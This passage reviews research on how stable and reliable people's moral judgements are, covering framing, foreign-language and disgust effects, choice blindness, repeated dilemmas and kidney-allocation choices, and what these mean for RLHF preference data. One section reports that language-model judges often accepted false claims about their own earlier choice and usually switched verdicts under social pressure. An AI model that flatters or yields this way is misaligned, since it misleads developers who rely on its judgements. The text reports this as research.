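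In this second experiment, all the students in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes could have contributed to the gap.

Later meta-analyses have found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.23 (g is almost identical to d). The average was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as Push, which would raise the share who push from 20% to about 30%. That increase is close to Costa and colleagues' first result and much smaller than their second. For impersonal dilemmas, such as Switch, and for everyday moral judgements, the averages were 0.11 and 0.12, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that there was no effect.

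The result for cases like Switch depends partly on the measure. The average effect for impersonal dilemmas was 0.27 when participants answered on a scale with several points, compared with 0.05 when they chose between two answers. Some people may therefore feel differently about Switch in a foreign language without changing their verdict. Costa and colleagues had also noted that acceptance of Switch was already so high that it had little room to rise.

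How well people know the language also seems to affect their judgements. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, the rise for Push was 32 percentage points among the less proficient students and 20 among the more proficient. A separate meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), confirmed the effect for cases like Push and found that more proficient speakers were less likely to choose the sacrifice. In *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 57 studies and described the results as inconsistent, but found that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas and rarely to impersonal ones.

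Researchers agree less about the cause. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone, so people pay more attention to the number of lives. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern of answers, but the foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas, and this did not explain the change for Push. They propose that people have less access to moral and social norms in a language they learned later. In further scenarios, the language affected judgements when the act broke such a norm.

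These explanations have opposite implications for how to learn what a person values. Her answer in the foreign language may be the better guide if strong emotion interferes with her judgement, but her answer in her native language is better if she has temporarily lost touch with norms she accepts.

The share of people who push the man does not show why they chose to. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that a person may choose the sacrifice because she cares more about the outcome or because she cares less about breaking a norm. For example, people with high levels of psychopathy choose the sacrifice more often, but they are unlikely to care more about everyone's welfare. A preference model fitted to these answers would give pushing a higher score in either case.

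### Disgust

Other experiments changed how the participants felt and kept the question the same. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then had them read about Dan, a student who chooses school discussion topics. About a third of those who felt the disgust judged that he had done something wrong, and one wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something."

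Simone Schnall and colleagues published four experiments in 2008 that became a standard reference for the idea that disgust makes moral judgements harsher. The experiments used a foul-smelling spray (about 127 participants), a disgusting room (45), a disgusting memory (67) and film clips (about 130). *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists the results for the room and the memory as not significant. Its author complains that researchers in this area tend to respond to such results by complicating the theory, for example by making the effect depend on how much people notice their own bodily sensations.

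In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether disgust unrelated to the act being judged affects moral judgement. The average effect was d = 0.11, which on an evenly divided yes-or-no question is the difference between about 52% and 48%. There were signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the estimate to −0.01.

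The average effect was largest for disgusting tastes and smells, so an experiment with a bitter drink should have had a good chance of showing one. Kendall Eskine and colleagues published such an experiment in 2011. They gave 57 participants water, fruit punch or a bitter herbal drink and asked them to rate how wrong six acts were, including shoplifting and eating one's dead dog. People who had the bitter drink gave much harsher ratings than those who had water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22). The effect was particularly large among the 19 political conservatives.

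Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated this experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples from the United States and Europe. When they pooled the samples, the effects were smaller than the original ones, some went in the opposite direction, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The same was true of the 142 conservatives they analysed separately. In one analysis, ratings were harsher after the bitter drink than after water, but not harsher than after the sweet drink. If disgust were the cause, they should have been harsher than after either.

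The original experiment's small size helps explain the contrast. It had between 15 and 21 people in each group after exclusions, so a difference between the bitter drink and water had to reach a d of about 0.7 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is near 0.1, a significant result from an experiment this small would greatly overestimate it.

Later researchers have also failed to find that disgust makes people condemn innocent acts like Dan's. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, in which disgust did not affect ratings of either neutral or wrong acts. Ghelfi and colleagues tested only the drink, and no one can rule out a small effect of some other kind of disgust. But there is currently little reason to expect that feeling disgusted while answering distorts people's moral judgements enough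 to matter.

### Altering a person's recorded answer

Some researchers change the record of a person's answers after the person has given them. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form. A hidden mechanism in the form then reversed some of the statements, so that a person who had agreed with a statement appeared to have agreed with its opposite. The researchers went through the answers with the participants and asked them to explain their views.

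Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that participants noticed between a third and a half of these alterations at the time, and that some defended the reversed position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues called the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness" in earlier experiments with photographs of faces, where people noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Choice blindness shows that a person's explanation of an answer is poor evidence that she originally gave that answer. It is not direct evidence that she would answer differently if asked again. She may have missed the swap because she never had much of a view, but she may also have forgotten her answer or trusted the form.

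Wu ran the test on the kind of task that supplies data for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses from a public data set by the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, Wu showed them their chosen response on a new page and asked for a written justification. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

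The headline figure makes that example look more typical than it is. Wu also classified the justifications by content. In 21% of the swaps, the participant gave reasons that fitted the substituted response. In 34.5%, the reasons fitted the participant's original choice, even though it was no longer on the screen. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it." So in about a third of cases, people seem to have partly remembered their real preference without objecting to the swap. Language models did most of this classification, which Wu acknowledges as a limitation.

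Wu argues that annotators' preferences take shape during the task and that the usual checks cannot detect this, but the experiment supports a more limited conclusion. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the original choice is recorded before any justification, so the share of swaps that went unnoticed (91%) is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. To estimate that, a researcher would have to show annotators the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work.

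Developers also use language models as judges in place of annotators, and Wu tested fifteen such models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The next message thanked it for choosing the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The model's earlier answer remains in the conversation, so it can use that answer to catch the error. When Wu asked the models for only their choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

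Social pressure had a much stronger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He trained two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% it fell by 4.5. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

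The Bradley-Terry formula makes this contrast unsurprising. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, the score gap is 2.2. Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowers A's win rate to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. The model becomes less confident but still ranks A above B, so its accuracy hardly changes.

Errors did more damage when they fell mainly on close calls. Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Undecided annotators would get only about half of the close calls wrong, so the test exaggerates the effect of indecision alone. It better represents an influence that pushes every close call the wrong way, and framing effects on finely balanced questions could come closer to doing this than indecision does.

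To see whether the damage would affect an AI system's output, Wu had the smaller reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the selections. The more labels Wu had reversed in training, the less the selections improved on a random pick. With half the labels reversed there was no improvement, as expected, because such labels contain no information about the preference. Yet even the model trained on those labels gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selections were steadily improving.

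The table compares the size of each effect with what later experiments found.

| Manipulation | Size of effect | Replication record |
|---|---|---|
| Wording about lives saved or lost | d = 0.50 in published experiments, 0.22 after correction for publication bias (McDonald and colleagues) | Often replicated with the disease problem; few tests with other moral cases |
| Judging oneself or another person | 25 percentage points in undergraduates, and 25 in the opposite direction in philosophers (Tobia and colleagues) | Not found in a larger study of both groups; another replication also failed |
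| Foreign language | g = 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as Push; no reliable effect for impersonal ones (Zhu and colleagues) | Replicated for cases like Push, but smaller than in the best-known experiment |
| Incidental disgust | d = 0.11, or −0.01 after correction for publication bias (Landy and Goodwin) | Bitter-drink experiment failed to replicate in 11 pooled samples (Ghelfi and colleagues) |
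| Altering a recorded answer | Half to two-thirds of swaps unnoticed in a moral survey, 91% in AI annotation (Wu) | Found with faces, moral attitudes and AI responses; the annotation result rests on 50 people |

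## Studies that ask the same people the same question again

Most researchers who study the effect of wording compare different people, so their results give only a minimum for the share who would change their own answer. The maximum can be far higher. Suppose that 60% of one large group approve of an act under one wording, and that 40% of a similar group approve of it under another. Each person would approve under both wordings, only under the first, only under the second, or under neither. If a, b, c and d are the percentages of people of each type, then:

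a + b = 60

a + c = 40

a + b + c + d = 100

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b − c = 20. The people in b and c would switch, so the share who would switch is b + c = 20 + 2c. The experiment does not determine c. If c is 0, 20% of people would switch, all in the same direction. But c could be as high as 40, if everyone who approves under the second wording would disapprove under the first. Then a and d are both 0, and everyone would switch.

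| | Approve under both | Only under the first | Only under the second | Under neither | Would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest switchers | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Answers to the two wordings unrelated | 24% | 36% | 16% | 24% | 52% |
| Most switchers | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

The possible share of people who would switch answers depends on the percentage who chose an option under each wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme under one wording and 22% under the other, so between 50% and 94% of people would switch. The framing effect that McDonald and colleagues estimated after correcting for publication bias is equivalent to about 54% choosing an option under one wording and 46% under the other, on an evenly divided question. In that case, anywhere from 8% to 100% of people could switch. We can therefore learn less about individuals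 from a between-subjects experiment when the average effect is smaller.

It would be strange if everyone switched, because 40% of people would have to react to the wording in the opposite way to the other 60%. Smaller movements against the trend are quite plausible, but researchers can only find them by asking the same people twice.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this criticism of earlier work on moral framing and test four types of framing effect by having the same people answer under different frames. They conclude that the results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgements are unreliable, which is a weaker claim than saying that most are.

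People's judgements can also depend on whether they consider two acts separately or together. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with a total of 719 participants. One act was killing a person directly to save many others, and the other was killing a person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated them side by side. The reversal also appeared when the same people evaluated the acts both ways, so it was not caused by comparing different groups.

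If people answer both versions of a question in one session, they may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, so the researcher will count too few changes. If the versions come a week apart, some people would have changed their answer even if the question had stayed the same, so the researcher will count too many. To work out how much of the change is due to the wording, researchers need to know how often people change their answers to an identical question.

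### The same dilemmas a week apart

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, studied 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. In each session, participants read five sacrificial dilemmas and answered yes or no to whether the sacrifice was appropriate. Each person's average across the five answers was compared between sessions. The correlation was 0.66, and the researchers described the judgements as "highly consistent".

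Helzer and colleagues ran two further studies, with 130 and 327 participants, in which each person made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to affect how often people endorse the sacrifice. They again found strong consistency. The contexts could still have had an effect, because people can keep their places relative to one another when everyone's answers shift.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked at each judgement separately. They recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British, and questioned them again six to eight days later. Excluding people who failed a check for careful reading left 288 participants. Each participant rated six dilemmas from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither".

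Footbridge is the familiar case of pushing a large man in front of a runaway railway car. In Shark and Gas, someone diverts a danger from five people towards one. In Transplant, a surgeon kills a patient for his organs. In Expedition, a hostage cuts another hostage's throat so that a guard will free the rest. In Baby, a mother smothers her crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with her.

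Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how often a rating changed at all, and how often it crossed the midpoint, which they call a reversal. They also counted moves off the midpoint and moves onto it. The results for the first two sessions were as follows:

| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Any change | Reversal | Moved off the midpoint | Moved onto the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 5% | 6% |
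| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 7% | 8% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 7% | 6% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 6% | 5% |

When a rating changed, it moved by 1.9 points on average. Reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most were larger than small shifts across the midpoint. About a quarter of the judgements changed between "should", "should not" and "neither" within about a week, counting both reversals and moves onto or off the midpoint.

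Order effects are an unlikely explanation, because each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times. The wording was also the same except for the characters' names, which the researchers changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. The 14% is therefore a rough baseline for a within-subjects framing experiment with a similar delay. If 20% of people reversed their judgement between two wordings a week apart, most of those reversals might have happened even if the wording had stayed the same.

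The reversals also came from many participants rather than a few erratic ones. Of the participants, 46% reversed none of their six judgements, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and 5% reversed more. If everyone had the same independent 14% chance of reversing each judgement, about 40% would reverse none, 40% one, 16% two and 4% more. These figures are close enough to the observed ones to suggest that people do not differ very much in how prone they are to reversals.

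The Transplant row shows that the correlation alone can mislead. People changed their ratings of Transplant least often, yet its correlation was among the lowest. A correlation depends on how large the changes within people are relative to the differences between them. Presumably almost everyone thinks that the surgeon should not kill the patient, so people differ little and a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation. The reversals on Transplant were large, at 4.6 points on average. Some may well have come from people who misread the question or the scale, since it is hard to believe that many were nearly undecided about killing the patient.

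### Did people change their minds for reasons?

A participant who reversed their judgement might have thought about the dilemma during the week, or argued about it with a friend, and come to a better view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited the participants back for a third session, again six to eight days later, and got usable answers from 241.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first checked whether the changes lasted, because a change of mind made for a reason usually should. People who had reversed a judgement between the first two sessions had about 4.9 times the odds of reversing it between the second and third, compared with people who had not. The researchers conclude that changes did not generally persist.

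That conclusion goes a little beyond the odds ratio, which compares two groups of people and does not measure the share of changes that lasted. Since 12% of all judgements reversed between the second and third sessions, a rough calculation suggests that about a third of the people who had reversed once did so again. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same data, gives a higher odds ratio of 7.6, which would raise the share to about two-fifths. With either odds ratio, most of the people who reversed once did not do so again.

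Suppose answers are random, so that a person says yes with a fixed probability p each week, whatever she said before. She changes and then changes back if she answers yes-no-yes or no-yes-no, which has a combined probability of p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p). Her change lasts if she answers yes-no-no or no-yes-yes, which has the same combined probability. So half of the people who change their answer the second time should change back the third time, whatever the value of p. The expected share is slightly lower here because some people choose the midpoint the third time. If every change were a settled change of mind, hardly anyone would change back. The estimates of a third and two-fifths are closer to what random variation predicts, but they are low enough that a fair number of the changes could be lasting.

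Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether reflective people changed their answers more often. They measured how willing participants were to revise their beliefs, how much they enjoyed thinking, and how well they did on problems with a tempting wrong answer. None of these scores predicted whether a rating would change. Two were weakly related to reversals, in opposite directions, and the short scale for enjoyment of thinking was unreliable.

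When asked directly, nearly half of the participants (46.5%) said they had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind as a result. Those who reported a change of mind accounted for 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 18.8% of the reversals. These shares are hardly larger than the group's share of the sample, so their ratings were not much more likely to change than other participants' ratings.

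Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misreport why they changed their answers. They suggest giving participants arguments against their judgements between sessions, to show what a reasoned change looks like in this kind of data. The evidence so far suggests that reasons are not the main cause of the reversals, but until someone runs such a study, we can't rule out that they cause some.

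Answers also became more consistent with repetition. Rehren reports that among the 241 people who completed all three sessions, the average correlation rose from 0.67 between the first two sessions to 0.74 between the last two. Participants may have formed a more settled view by answering, or they may just have remembered their earlier answers.

### Moral questionnaires over months and years

Sacrificial dilemmas are supposed to be hard, so Rehren predicted in his thesis that people would waver over them more than over other moral questions. He tested this by comparing the dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and includes statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers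 seven areas, including family, reciprocity and property.

In a study published in 2011, Jesse Graham and colleagues gave the first questionnaire twice to 123 students. Oliver Curry and colleagues gave both questionnaires twice to 137 people with an average age of 53, and published the results in 2019. Peter Hatemi and colleagues, also in 2019, published data on 127 people who answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times over about three and a half years. Rehren used these data to count changes in individual answers.

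| What people judged | Interval | Test-retest correlations | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 | 8–20% |
| Moral Foundations, average for each foundation (Graham and colleagues) | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 | – |
| Moral Foundations, average for each foundation (Curry and colleagues) | 1 month | 0.46–0.75 | – |
| Morality-as-Cooperation, average for each area (Curry and colleagues) | 1 month | 0.66–0.87 | – |
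| Moral Foundations, single statements (Hatemi and colleagues) | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | 10–15% |
| Moral Foundations, single statements (Hatemi and colleagues) | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | 13–20% |

Rehren's prediction failed, because judgements about the dilemmas were about as stable as answers to the questionnaires. The correlations for averages are not quite comparable with the others, since averaging several answers removes some random variation. The data from Hatemi and colleagues are a better comparison because they concern single statements.

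In those data, people reversed about as many of their answers over a year or more as participants in the dilemma study did in a week. If the reversals came mainly from a steady drift in people's values, there should have been far more of them after two and a half years. Most of the variation seems to be present after a few days and to grow little after that. However, this compares different people answering different questions on different scales. A firm conclusion would require the same people to answer both kinds of question after both short and long intervals.

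General statements and invented dilemmas may also be poor guides to people's strongest convictions. Luttrell and Togans (2020) point out in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes tend to survive a direct challenge when people see them as having a moral basis. Someone who has argued about capital punishment for years may well answer a question about it more consistently than a question about sharks.

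### Why the same correlation looks good to one team and bad to another

Helzer and colleagues took a correlation of 0.66 as evidence of consistency, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same figure worrying. They disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Helzer and colleagues wanted to know whether some people are consistently more utilitarian than others, so one changed answer matters little if a person's overall tendency stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted to know whether a person gives the same verdict on the same act each time, so every reversal counts as inconsistency.

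The two figures also measure different things, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat theirs as a replication. Theirs is the average of six correlations, each for a single dilemma. The earlier figure is a single correlation between averages of five answers. Averages should be steadier than single answers, because random changes in different dilemmas partly cancel out. If r is the test-retest correlation for a single dilemma and c is the correlation between answers to two different dilemmas, then the test-retest correlation for the average of k dilemmas is roughly:

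[r + (k − 1)c] / [1 + (k − 1)c]

This assumes that the ratings of each dilemma vary by the same amount and that the random changes are unrelated. With r = 0.66, k = 6 and, for illustration, c = 0.3, the result is 2.16/2.5, or about 0.86. So if Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had averaged their participants' ratings, they would probably have found a much higher correlation than 0.66. Individual answers in the study by Helzer and colleagues were probably less stable than the headline figure suggests, perhaps because a yes or no answer can record a small change of opinion only as a complete reversal.

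Psychologists who design tests often regard a test-retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate. The 95% confidence interval for Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's overall figure runs from 0.58 to 0.72, so it just includes this threshold. But the threshold is a convention, and they argue that how much error is acceptable depends on what the measure is used for. Some researchers classify people as utilitarian or not from their answer to a single dilemma. With a reversal rate of 14%, this method would classify about one person in seven differently in different weeks.

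Much of this could be measurement error, the difference between the answer a person records and the view she holds. In the simplest model, each rating is the sum of a stable view and a random error. The test-retest correlation is then the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between people. A correlation of 0.66 would mean about two-thirds of the variation is stable and one-third is error. But error in this model includes everything that differs between the two occasions, whether the person misread a sentence or really did think differently that day.

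Carelessness must account for some of the changed answers. In the first session, 67 of the 461 participants failed the attention check, and 68 of the 356 who returned failed it in the second. The researchers excluded these people, but those who passed one check could still have read a dilemma carelessly. People may also take invented dilemmas less seriously than real decisions, in which case their judgements about real decisions could be steadier than these answers.

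Researchers can separate slips from real changes by checking whether answers to different questions move together. A slip on a question about harm should be unrelated to a slip on a question about fairness. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) had psychology students answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in under half an hour, and analysed the answers of 66 of them. The students used a slider without numbers, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer from memory.

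The changes were small, with no overall trend after the first round. In the best-fitting statistical model, a student's answers about harm and fairness tended to rise or fall together from one round to the next, as did their answers about loyalty, authority and purity. The model already accounted for rounds in which a student moved the slider further for every question, so a general change in slider use would not explain the pattern. The sample was small and 90% of the students recruited were women, but the result suggests that some of the variation is in what people value at that moment, not only in how they record it.

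## Repeated answers in data collected to train AI

AI developers usually ask people to choose between two options or score a single response, rather than rate trolley cases or fill in questionnaires about fairness and loyalty. They normally ask only once. If many people would have answered differently on another day, a preference model fitted to their answers will be a poor guide to what they value. To find out whether people's answers change, some researchers have asked them to make the same choices about kidney transplants several times. Others have searched existing RLHF data for items that an annotator happened to score more than once.

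### Choosing who gets a kidney

More patients need a kidney transplant than there are kidneys available, and some researchers want AI systems that help to allocate kidneys to reflect people's moral views. To learn those views, they describe two invented patients and ask which of them should receive the only kidney. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used this pair, among others:

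| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Children who depend on the patient | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Hours of work per week after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

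Patient A has waited longer, could work more, has no criminal record and is of normal weight. Patient B has more children, would gain more years, did not drink and is slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

This task is closer to RLHF than a trolley dilemma is, because people compare two options of the same kind and have to pick one. Researchers also analyse the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that a patient's score is a weighted sum of his or her features, so the log-odds of choosing A depend on the differences between the patients:

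ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + β₈(A₈ − B₈)

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight the person gives it. If someone's weight for each year of life gained is 0.2, Patient B's five extra years move the log-odds by 1 in B's favour.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already tried a version of the task with fewer features. They asked people to judge 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and brought six of the pairs back every time. Nineteen people gave enough answers to analyse in one experiment, and 52 in another. Some of the repeated pairs had an obvious winner, and people gave their own usual answer to these about 99% of the time. On the four pairs that really divided opinion, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 14% of the time. (The paper's abstract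 gives a range of 10 to 18%.)

Careless clicking is unlikely to explain this. When participants in the larger experiment were asked to confirm each choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time. Leaving out quick answers did not make the remaining ones more stable. On the contested pairs, people also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

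The best predictor of stability was how close the two patients' scores were in a Bradley-Terry model of that person's own choices. On the contested pairs, the rank correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.54. The amount people had to compare alone does not explain stability, because one of the obvious pairs differed in all five features, as the contested pairs did, and answers to it were still 99% stable.

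### A larger study of the same choices

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more people. Each person took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and judged 60 pairs in each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

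The results come from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. These 404 may well be more careful than the people who dropped out, in which case the study underestimates how often people in general change their answers.

For each person and each repeated pair, the researchers defined the dominant response as the patient whom the person chose at least half the time. They then calculated:

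response stability = (number of times the person chose the dominant response) / (number of times the person saw the pair)

Someone who sees a pair six times and chooses Patient A five times has a response stability of 5/6, or 0.83. Instability is 1 minus stability, which here is 0.17. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, for a person who chooses each patient equally often.

Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the six pairs. It was lowest for the two pairs with the fewest conflicts between features. The researchers had picked the six pairs from 17 candidates to cover a wide range of disagreement, so these percentages don't describe kidney decisions in general.

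As in the earlier study, people's answers were less stable when the Bradley-Terry model gave the two patients similar scores. Answers were also less stable among people whose choices seemed to depend on many features, and slightly less stable among people who were slow to answer. Keswani and colleagues take these associations as evidence that instability is more than random noise.

The association with close scores does not support that conclusion, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more departures from the favoured choice when scores are close, and it treats all of them as random. Evidence against the model would have to show that the scores themselves change.

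### Why measures of instability are not interchangeable

The 6 to 20% in the kidney study is not directly comparable with the 8 to 20% of reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for sacrificial dilemmas, because response stability compares each answer with the person's usual one, while a reversal is a difference between their answers on two particular occasions.

Suppose a person chooses Patient A with a constant probability of 0.9. She departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, but her answers on two occasions disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The second figure is almost twice the first, although her behaviour is the same in both calculations.

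A further complication is that the kidney researchers have to work out the usual answer from the same few responses. Someone who tosses a coin every time has no usual answer, but after six showings one patient will normally be ahead. Her average departure from whichever patient is ahead is only 34%, although the true rate is 50%. This table gives the expected results for three people who each see a pair six times:

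| Chance of choosing the favoured patient | Average departure from the usual answer | Chance that two given answers disagree | Chance of changing at least once in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 75% | 24% | 37.5% | 82% |
| 50% | 34% | 50% | 97% |

The last column explains why only 5 of the 52 participants in Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment gave perfectly stable answers to all six repeated pairs. Each participant could see these pairs up to 120 times in total. A person who gave her usual answer 99% of the time would have a 70% chance of departing from it at least once in 120 answers. The share of people who never change falls with every repetition, so it can't be interpreted without the number of repetitions.

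Converting the kidney results to rates of disagreement between two occasions requires an assumption about which people are inconsistent. If everyone is equally likely to depart from their usual answer, departure rates of 6 to 20% become disagreement rates of 11 to 32%. If a few people answer at random and everyone else always gives the same answer, the rates stay at 6 to 20%, because someone answering at random departs from their usual answer half the time and also disagrees with their previous answer half the time. The real rates should lie between these extremes, which would make people about as inconsistent on the kidney choices as on the dilemmas, or somewhat more so. This comparison is still rough, because the dilemma study let people choose a neutral midpoint and the kidney study did not.

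### Do people change how they decide?

A person may give a different answer because she has come to care less about, say, criminal records. If so, her answers to many pairs should shift in the same direction, including pairs that she sees only once. Keswani and colleagues looked for this by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and calculated:

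model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between model stability and elapsed time. People's priorities may have drifted a little over the roughly week-long study. But elapsed time explains very little of the disagreement between models, and much of it exists even between sessions close together.

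Some of that disagreement arises because sixty choices are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so two models of the same person will differ even if the person hasn't changed. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues used an artificial decision-maker that always applied the same ranking of features. It gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, used the number of dependents to break ties, and so on down the list. In their larger experiment, models fitted to its choices in different sessions made the same prediction for about 89% of all possible pairs. The figure was about 80% for models of the same real person and 73% for models of different people.

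Boerstler and colleagues conclude from the gap between 80% and 89% that people change how they decide from session to session. That is possible, but their artificial decision-maker never chooses randomly. A real person with fixed weights who sometimes picks the lower-scoring patient would also produce models that agree less than 89% of the time. A fairer baseline would simulate each person's choices from a single Bradley-Terry model, including its usual randomness, and measure how often the session models agree. If the models of real people agreed less often than the simulated ones, people's weights would have to be changing.

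Keswani and colleagues also suggest that people change in different ways. They split participants into four groups, at the median for response stability and the median for model stability, so "unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant. To describe each person's approach, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions in each session, and how evenly those contributions were spread across features.

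| Answers | Model | People | What the fitted models show | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features matter, and fewer over time | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same trend, from a more complex starting point | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features matter throughout | Little change in preferences, despite changing answers |
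| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Importance is spread most widely and shifts between features | Changing priorities, or more random answers |

Most people were in the first or last row, because response stability and model stability were strongly correlated (0.65). This correlation is unsurprising, since someone who answers more randomly will have less stable answers and less stable models.

The evidence for the last mechanism is also weaker than it looks. The researchers measured shifting importance as a running total of all the changes so far, so the measure can only go up. Among people in the bottom row, it rose steeply from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. The more relevant result is that it rose more in this group than in the others, but either changing priorities or random answering could produce that difference.

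Cumulative model stability, which the researchers used to sort people into groups, is also a total. It adds up the agreement between each session and the next, and the paper describes no adjustment for missed sessions. Someone who completed five sessions could therefore count as more stable than an equally steady person who completed three.

The trend towards simpler models is better supported, but it could have several causes. Participants may have tired of reading eight features per patient and relied on the one that mattered most to them. They may also have worked out, over a few hundred choices, what they really cared about. Keswani and colleagues accept that the choices alone cannot identify the cause, because they do not record why a person chose differently.

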